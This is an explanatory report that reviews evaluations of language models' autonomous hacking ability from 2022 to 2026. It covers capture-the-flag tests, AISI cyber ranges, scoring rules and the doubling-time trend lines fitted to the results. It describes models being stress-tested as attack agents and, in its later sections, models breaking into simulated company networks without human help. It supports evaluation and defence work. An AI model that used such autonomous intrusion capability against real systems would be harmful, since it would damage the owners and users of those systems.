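# Whether AI hacking ability grew gradually or in jumps, 2022 to 2026

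## What hacking ability consists of and what would count as a jump

Hacking means getting a computer system to do something its owner did not mean to allow. Since the end of 2022, people have been asking how well language models can do it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. A model that can write code and has a way to run it can also search other people's software for weaknesses, write programs that exploit them, and move from one machine to another.

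The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has one of the longest public records of this ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* said that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and nobody had planted a way in.

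Less than three years separate the beginners' failures from the broken network. Ability could have improved steadily over that time, or barely changed until a sudden jump near the end. Telling which happened requires results from the years in between and some care about what each test measured.

### Flaws, exploits and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weak security procedures and internal controls. An administrator's password left in a public file would count, even if the surrounding code had no flaws.

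Once maintainers learn of a vulnerability, they can write a fix, but users remain exposed until they install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A sophisticated exploit can take a human days or weeks to make, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank.

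Most tests of hacking ability come in one of two forms. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained puzzle, like those used in hacking contests, in which the solver must retrieve a string of characters, the flag, hidden inside a target system. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The early ranges were easier to attack than most real networks. According to AISI, the attacker started with access, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alerts.

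A model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold that replaced older turns with a summary the model had written when the session record passed 130,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt, and it serves as a measure of the computing used. Elicitation is the effort testers put into scaffolds, prompts and settings to draw out what a model can do.

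Token budgets vary widely between tests. AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on some puzzles, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on its ranges. The budget can determine whether a model succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers run the same task several times. The share of runs that succeed is called pass@1. Some published scores instead count a task as solved if any one of several attempts worked. OpenAI, for instance, reports results on its own cyber ranges as pass@16, meaning at least one success in sixteen attempts. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or about 99.7%. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker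 can retry unnoticed, and the lower one when the first failure would raise the alarm.

### Four abilities

The simplest of the four abilities is solving contained puzzles. CTF tasks test particular skills, such as working out what a program does from its compiled code. Unlike real targets, these tasks are guaranteed to have a solution within a small area.

Finding unknown flaws (zero-days) is harder to measure, because it means searching real software that may not contain any. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI wrote in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* that it knew of no test of finding flaws in source code on which the top scores still had room to rise. Much of the evidence therefore consists of counts of flaws reported in real products, which also rise when companies pay for more searching.

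Exploit development begins once a flaw has been found. The tester typically gives the model a description of the vulnerability and asks for a working exploit. Epoch AI illustrates how this differs from discovery with a flaw that lets an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. Discovery means spotting the faulty lines of code, while exploit development means finding an input that corrupts the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run the attacker's own instructions.

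The remaining skill is chaining steps across a network, where the attacker has to get in, look around, gain further access and reach an objective several machines away. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) was designed to test this because isolated puzzles and single exploits do not. It included 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, along with 8 company-like networks containing a total of 156 internal machines. The AI systems of mid-2026 completed a fair portion of the tasks, but they missed less obvious ways in, performed inconsistently from run to run, and fell for honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to expose intruders.

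These abilities support one another, but a model can be strong in one and weak in another. It might be excellent at spotting suspicious code and poor at exploiting it. A network attack may also need no zero-day if the network is full of old, unfixed flaws. So there is no reason to expect all four to have grown at the same rate, and a jump in one is by itself only weak evidence about the others.

### Skill, scores and consequences

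A jump in AI hacking can mean a jump in the underlying skill, in test scores, or in real-world consequences. The skill can only be inferred from scores, which can change even when the skill does not. AISI gives the example of a recent model that could solve puzzles that take an expert about 40 minutes when it had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the same model could solve puzzles that take an expert around 4 hours. If the testers had raised the budget between one model and the next, the chart would have shown a sixfold jump that came entirely from the budget.

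Saturation causes errors in the other direction. A test is saturated when strong models solve nearly all of it. Two models that score 95% and 97% may differ greatly in skill, but the test has no harder tasks that could show the difference.

When a long task is scored only on full completion, small gains in reliability on each step can produce a jump in the score. Suppose an attack has 32 linked steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently and with no second tries. Its chance of finishing is p³², which is about 3% when p is 90%, 19% at 95%, 52% at 98% and 72% at 99%. This calculation is simplified, since real steps vary in difficulty and agents do retry, but it explains why AISI reports the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full completions. The average can rise smoothly while full completions rise suddenly. Such a jump is still meaningful,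 because an attacker may gain little from an attack that stalls at step 20.

The consequences of AI hacking ability also depend on who has access to the model, what it costs, and how quickly defenders repair their systems, and they can lag well behind the ability itself. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such a rise since September. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attacks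 can surge in this way when older AI skills reach more people, even if the most capable models did not improve sharply that month.

### What a jump would look like

Steady growth can be fast. Testers often express ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of six months, a horizon of 15 minutes grows to an hour after one year and 16 hours after three years. There is no jump in that series, but anyone who tested only at the beginning and the end would probably think there was one.

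A jump is better understood as a departure from the trend. Analysts plot the best models' scores against their release dates, fit a line to the earlier ones, and calculate when that line would reach a new model's score. A model released in April with a score the line reaches in November is seven months ahead of trend, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A single model far above the line would suggest a one-off break if later models fell back towards it, but analysts would need a new line if later models stayed above it and kept pulling away.

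The other sign of a jump is a move from near zero to reliable success in a single release. Zero Energy, the hardened network of December 2026, is an example. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. But GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes were all on the same network, so they are only one data point on how hard a target the model can handle.

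The same change of model produced a less clear-cut result on a test with many targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks that involve finding zero-days in real systems. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top tier, Elite. Irregular calls this a "sharp increase", which seems fair, but success did not go from 0% to 100% at any difficulty level.

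Releases are also a poor unit of time because companies space them unevenly. Each released model is only one checkpoint, a version saved during or after training, so one large step seen by outsiders may have been several smaller ones inside the company. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview and got stronger results from the newer one, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Good evidence of steady growth would be successive models landing near the trend line, success rates passing through 10%, 30% and 60% as they rise, and models passing harder tests at about the intervals the line implies, all at matched budgets.

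### What counts as warning

Observers might have used early weak results to predict three things about later strong ones, each harder to predict than the last. The first is that ability would rise, which is enough to justify building harder tests and repairing old systems. The second is how fast it would rise, which would help defenders judge whether they had years or months to prepare. The third is when AI would reach a given threshold, such as the first unaided break-in to a hardened network. A company deciding which safeguards its next model needs would want this third prediction.

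Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. AISI found the direction and the rapid growth consistent across its models and methods, but said it could not tell from its evidence how the pace would change, when models would reach any particular threshold, or how they would fare against defended real-world systems. Scores near zero are an especially poor guide to timing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, mentions hard tasks on which success rates had until recently been close to zero. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task gets the same score whether it is a month or three years away from succeeding.

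### The models, and the disagreement about them

A handful of models mark the main points between 2022 and 2026.

| Model | Developer | Date | Place in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022 | Start of AISI's chart of puzzle scores |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | OpenAI's leading model of 2023 |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview) | Early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering |
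| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | Oldest model AISI ran on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Best on that range before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | First to finish The Last Ones; open only to selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Spring 2026 | Second to finish it |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Solved Zero Energy; replaced GPT-5.6 Sol |
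| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Solved Zero Energy faster and at lower cost |

GPT-5.5 matters to the argument because it came from a different company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains of that spring extended beyond one family of models. Mathrubhumi reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", a cybersecurity risk threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

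Observers disagree about whether this sequence shows jumps. IAPS sees one in Opus 4.6 and another in Mythos Preview two months later. The NCSC titled its response to the December results *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI has fitted an exponential trend to its puzzle scores and left open whether the spring 2026 models were a one-time break from that trend or the start of a faster one. Epoch AI sees a clear jump in the ability to build exploits but is much less sure of one in the ability to find flaws.

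## Capture-the-flag puzzles, from beginner failures to solved tests

Contest puzzles are a good place to start on that disagreement because testers have scores for the whole period from GPT-3.5 to Mythos Preview. However, strong models now solve nearly all the puzzles in these tests, so the latest scores are weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

### How an agent captures a flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) presents 40 puzzles and the agent used to attempt them. The agent starts with a short description of the goal and a folder of files, and it controls a Linux machine with security tools. On each turn, the model comments on the last output, updates its plan and writes one command. In the 2024 tests, the model could see only the original prompt and its last three turns, and it had 15 turns to finish. A program then compared the string the model submitted with the correct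 flag.

One of the puzzles is a website that asks for a one-time password at login. Its files contain a username and password, and the code that checks one-time passwords has a bug. The agent gets a copy of the files, but the flag in that copy is a dummy. The real flag is on a running server, and the agent has to exploit both weaknesses to get it.

Each puzzle is scored 1 or 0, so an agent that understands everything but fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that understood nothing. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also broke the puzzles into subtasks, which are questions about intermediate steps, such as which file contains the bug. In one guided run on the login puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the wrong file, was then given a question that mentioned the right one, and captured the flag. A captured flag can therefore overstate what an agent worked out for itself. *How Do LLM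 Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises a similar objection to unguided tests, where a captured flag doesn't show how the agent got it.

### The early record, 2023 and 2024

Results from before 2025 come from models that companies have long since replaced, but they matter here as the start of the curve.

*InterCode* (2023) drew 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them and struggled with those that required several steps of investigation. The puzzles were easy, taking the InterCode team an average of 3.5 minutes each, according to Zhang and colleagues. A few had no working solution, so 40% slightly understates GPT-4's ability. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) dropped those puzzles when it reran the set.

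Google found much the same with its own models. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini family, reports that Gemini Advanced and the Ultra model solved various entry-level puzzles, but that every model had trouble with longer exploration and planning. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), Google DeepMind's broader 2024 review of dangerous capabilities also used the InterCode puzzles to test all three tiers of Gemini.

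Harder sets followed that year. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) collected 200 challenges, which Zhang and colleagues rate as university level. Cybench, launched in August 2024, aimed at professional level and took its 40 puzzles from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. Its main improvement was an objective measure of difficulty. For each puzzle, Zhang and colleagues recorded the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the contest took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

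The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 puzzles (17.5%) with one attempt at each. GPT-4o solved 5, and OpenAI's o1-preview, added in a later revision, solved 4. First-solve time strongly predicted which puzzles the models failed. Of the puzzles that the fastest humans had solved in 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model, but no model solved any that had taken longer.

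With help, models could solve puzzles beyond this 11-minute limit. Guided by the subtask questions, GPT-4o solved a puzzle with a first-solve time of 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same guidance, a more flexible terminal and three attempts, solved one that had taken humans just over two hours. The o1-preview model captured only four flags but answered 46.8% of the subtask questions correctly, the highest share of any model. The questions gave hints, so that figure overstates what the models could do unaided. Still, models were completing many of the intermediate steps in puzzles they almost always failed, which the published flag counts did not show.

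### Cybench, solved in about 18 months

Anthropic has reported Cybench scores for most of its later models, though not always on the same terms.

| Model | Released | What counts as success | Cybench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | One attempt | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Any of ten attempts | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Any of ten attempts | 76.5% |
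| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Average single attempt | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Average single attempt | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Average single attempt | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Average single attempt | 100% |

The top row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the next two from Anthropic, which noted that its models' success rate had doubled in about six months. The last four come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, for which the company ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of limits in its infrastructure. Mythos Preview made ten attempts at each puzzle, and the other three models made thirty.

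The table's apparent leap in the autumn of 2025 may be partly due to grading errors in the older scores. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the puzzles when it had ten tries at each, and two months later Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of single tries, a much stricter standard. Anthropic warned that its newer figures may not match older ones, because its grader had been marking some correct answers as wrong. The older scores were probably too low by some unknown amount. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 at least share a scoring rule, as do the last four models, and neither group's scores rise from near zero to complete success.

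The later models also went far beyond the 11-minute limit of 2024. The hardest Cybench puzzle took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview now solve it on every attempt, unless it was among the five puzzles that Anthropic left out.

### AISI's four levels of difficulty

AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest tier, "technical non-expert", suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. The 70 tasks AISI keeps for comparisons over time consist of 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks.

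In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and by the second half of 2025 AISI put the figure at about 50%. No model completed any expert task before April 2025. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert attempts.

The rise from zero to 73% on expert tasks is the most dramatic result in the puzzle record, but it has limitations. There are few expert tasks, so each one affects the score noticeably. With eight tasks, each is worth 12.5 percentage points. AISI also used its larger token budget only for the two harder tiers, and its chart for those tiers begins with models from August 2025, so larger budgets may explain some of the rise. The starting point of zero is for all models released before April 2025. Several generations of models came out between those and Mythos Preview, so the 73% does not measure how much Mythos Preview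 improved on its predecessor.

### OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI published the clearest candidate for a sudden jump. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If these scores measure puzzle-solving skill, that skill nearly tripled in three months.

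The review *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* gives a score of 50% for GPT-5-Codex, a model in between. The rise was still very fast, but it came in two steps of about 25 points each.

The scoring rule makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that a professional-level challenge counted as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, the score would be 1 − (1 − p)¹², where p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the published rise from 27% to 76% would mean that p rose from about 2.6% to about 11.2%. If instead each model always solved some challenges and never solved the others, extra attempts would make no difference, and the average success rate per attempt would also have risen from 27% to 76%. Real challenges fall between these extremes. The scores are therefore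 good evidence that the newer model could solve many more challenges when given twelve attempts, but weaker evidence about how reliably it solved them.

OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to keep working for longer. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools produce long logs that fill it quickly. OpenAI had trained the model to condense its record when the window filled up and then carry on, a technique the company calls compaction, and let it use up to ten windows per attempt. This is a real gain in ability, since an attacker would benefit from it too, but it is different from a sudden improvement in spotting weaknesses.

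Irregular, an outside tester, found no gain when it ran the same model on its own challenges, which covered network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and avoiding detection. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* calls it "bizarre" that OpenAI printed this without comment. A partial explanation, given in the system card, is that Irregular did not make full use of compaction. If compaction produced most of OpenAI's gain, a test that used little of it would miss most of the gain. Irregular's challenges also differed from OpenAI's and were few. Either way, the rise from 27% to 76% depended heavily on the conditions of OpenAI's test and does not show that hacking skill in general tripled.

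### Against human contestants

Early comparisons with human contestants are limited, though they should be easier to interpret than percentages on a private test. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes CTFAgent, an agent that solved 19 of the 46 challenges in the picoCTF 2024 contest. It scored 1,875 points, enough to place in the top 23.6% of teams. In forensics and the exploitation of compiled programs, it came close to human contestants of similar overall skill.

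CTFAgent placed in the top quarter of a contest with 6,957 participants, but picoCTF is aimed at high-school students, so many of the teams it beat were probably beginners. It solved 41% of the challenges, almost the same share that GPT-4 solved of the InterCode puzzles, which also came from picoCTF. This fits the other results from 2024, when agents were competent at beginner level but had not yet shown much ability above it.

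Another comparison with humans gave inconsistent results. Anthropic's Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals of a university contest but scored no points in the 2023 finals, according to the paper that introduced the NYU set.

### Solutions in the training data

The likely reason, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the 2022 puzzles were old enough to be in Claude 3's training data and the 2023 puzzles were not. Contestants often publish their solutions, and a model trained on a puzzle's solution may recall the answer, or at least the trick, without being able to solve a new puzzle of the same difficulty. The 2023 finals might also have been harder, and two contests are a small sample, but harder puzzles alone would not easily explain a drop from above the median to zero.

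Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid leaked solutions by choosing recent puzzles. Nearly all the successful runs in their tests were on puzzles released after the model's training data ended, so leaks had little effect on most of the 2024 scores. They could not rule out an effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top-scoring model, because its training data ran to April 2024.

That protection no longer holds. The contest organisers had released their challenges with detailed write-ups, and Zhang and colleagues made their code and data public in 2024, more than a year before the Claude models that scored between 89% and 100% came out. OpenAI had the same problem with a version of its open-weight gpt-oss model that it had trained to be good at hacking. The training had included university-level challenges, so the company left the model's score on them off its chart, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b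 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Developers can also train models on this type of puzzle without leaking any particular answer. One system, CTF-Dojo, packages 658 challenges and uses 486 successful attempts as training material. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites gains of up to 11.6 percentage points from it. This training teaches a real skill, but perhaps a narrower one than hacking, because the model practices the same kind of small, guaranteed-solvable problem that testers will later use to score it.

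For Cybench alone, it is hard to say how much of the rise since 2024 could be recall. The best reason to think that most of the rise is real is that scores also climbed on AISI's tasks. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, so models cannot have memorised published write-ups of them. Leakage probably helped models solve Cybench somewhat sooner, but did not create the trend.

### Tiers falling in turn, or steps from single releases

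There is a way of reading this record on which nothing abrupt happened. Suppose that ability grows steadily and that each tier of puzzles has its own S-curve: scores stay near zero while the tier is out of reach, climb quickly once ability gets close, and flatten near 100%. In the simplest version the success rate at time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which the tier reaches 50% and k sets how steep the climb is. Harder tiers have a later t₀. Anyone watching a single tier sees a long silence followed by a rapid rise, while someone watching all of them sees one after another give way at a regular pace.

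Much of the record fits this pattern. In 2023, models could already solve some high-school puzzles but could rarely do AISI's apprentice tasks. They reached a 50% success rate on apprentice tasks in 2025, the same year a model first completed an expert task. The sharp limit at 11 minutes in the 2024 Cybench results also fits, because a steep S-curve would produce such a cutoff when puzzles tested on a single date are ordered by difficulty.

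AISI's numbers contradict the simplest version, though. On an S-curve of this form, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), grow by a constant factor in equal periods. Success on apprentice tasks rose from 9% to 50% in about two years, so the odds grew tenfold, from roughly 0.1 to 1. Even on the generous assumption that models already succeeded on 5% of expert tasks just before April 2025, the odds had to grow about 50-fold to reach 73%. That growth took one year, whereas at the apprentice tier's pace it would have taken well over three.

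So either progress sped up, or the two tiers are not comparable. The second explanation has some support, because models had twenty times as many tokens on the expert tasks. Models also tend to start solving a few tasks of similar difficulty at about the same time, which gives a steeper curve than a large and varied group would. AISI's figures are not enough to separate these effects from a true acceleration, but they do suggest that progress was not "gradual" if that means a constant pace.

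OpenAI's late-2025 figures are the best support for the rival reading, that a few releases produced most of the gains, but they look less abrupt once GPT-5-Codex is on the chart and Irregular's test is taken into account. AISI has described the spring 2026 results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "some of the largest jumps" since its testing began, though that judgement covers its network tests as well as its puzzles. When AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, it wrote of "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and reserved "significant improvement" for attacks across a network.

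The puzzle evidence up to early 2026 suggests that models climbed through the tiers quickly, and probably at an increasing pace, rather than in a few isolated leaps. After that, puzzle scores can't be used to tell how ability grew. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two months apart, both score 100% on Cybench, but on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

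AISI's own puzzles are also close to being fully solved. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or more. With just 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit, and solved the sixth after AISI removed it. The 73% on expert tasks was lower, which may be because AISI had since received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and because a puzzle that takes a long time does not necessarily require ten years of experience. Still, neither result left much room for improvement. Anthropic had reached the same point with its own tests by April 2026, and said it was considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag scores at all.

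## The trend lines fitted to hacking scores

Puzzle scores have little room to rise as they approach 100%. Time horizons, which measure tasks by how long a human expert would need, partly avoid this problem because they can keep rising after models have solved every task in one test. One chart can therefore compare models released years apart, and a line fitted to the points gives a rate of growth.

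### From human timings to a doubling time

Most of the lines for hacking use a method from METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 software tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, collecting more than 800 timings that total 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow person. For 21 tasks without timings, they used researchers' estimates.

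Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each model. It gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, by setting p to 0.8 and solving for t:

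80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be about 6 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

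A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. It also hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

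The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon has a constant doubling time of d months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic trend, which accelerates faster than an exponential, but both fit the data worse.

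Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than the horizon of any particular model. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. But the factor varied between models in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the tasks and expanded the set to 228. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. Both doubling times were fitted to mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so produce a slightly different trend.

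### Estimates for hacking

Sean Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work personally, was early in applying the method to hacking. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019, reaching 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, roughly a tenth of METR's figure for software.

The 6-minute figure is probably too low. Only the Cybench puzzles came with real human times, and those were from the fastest team in each contest, so a typical expert would take longer. Peters used the Cybench times as reference points for other puzzles and estimated most of the remaining task lengths with help from a language model. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool uses on the hardest sets.

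A bigger problem with the five-month doubling time is that the early end of the trend line lies outside the range of task lengths Peters tested. Extending the line back from 6 minutes in mid-2025 to late 2019 gives a horizon of about four hundredths of a second, nearly 10,000 times shorter. The shortest task in the study took half a second. The oldest models also received zeros on all the contest puzzles without attempting them.

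Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, acknowledged several of these weaknesses and announced a follow-up with Jack Payne. Grants for this work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to Peters in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Its 2026 study used 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten professional hackers helped calibrate. Clark, in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's doubling times of 9.8 months for leading models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, above both trend lines.

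The estimated doubling time since 2019 rose from about five months to almost ten between two studies from the same line of work. Much of the difference comes from how the oldest models are scored. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the 2019 model GPT-2 at 30 seconds in the Lyptus study. Going from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours over seven years takes about 8.6 doublings, or one every 9.8 months. Because a long-run doubling time depends heavily on how a test scores models that could do almost nothing, the trend since 2024 is a better guide to recent growth.

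AISI fitted trend lines to results on its own puzzles, limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 its estimate for the 80% horizon was every 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. AISI describes this as an acceleration, but some of the change may come from the starting date. Its December 2025 trends report covered models going back to 2022, and if the November line did too, it included a slower period that the February line left out.

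As a check, AISI used METR's software results for the same period to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% success. This is reassuringly close to its own 4.7 months, though the two sets of tasks don't measure entirely separate skills, because METR's include some cybersecurity. The agreement also depends on which METR figure is used, as METR's own estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon since 2024 is 89 days, or about 2.9 months.

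| Estimate | Tasks | Models | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to late 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
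| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2019 | 50% | 6.5 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months |

The estimates that start in 2024 all fall between about three and six months. Lyptus Research and METR both found slower growth over the longer period, so growth apparently sped up well before Mythos Preview. This fits the puzzle results, in which models improved faster on AISI's expert tier than on its apprentice tier. A single constant rate would describe growth poorly even without the spring 2026 results.

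### What the lines implied for spring 2026

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview came out just over six months later. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, six months of growth would bring it to

16 × 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 39 minutes

and at 8 months per doubling it would reach only about 27 minutes. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the same token limit.

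Comparing 16 minutes with eight hours greatly overstates the growth in the horizon that AISI measured. The comparison implies a 30-fold increase in six months, which is almost five doublings, or one every five or six weeks.

One reason is that Sonnet 4.5 is a single model, and any single model can sit above or below a line that summarises all the leading models. Individual horizons are also very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours on software, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. A growth rate calculated from two such horizons includes the errors in both.

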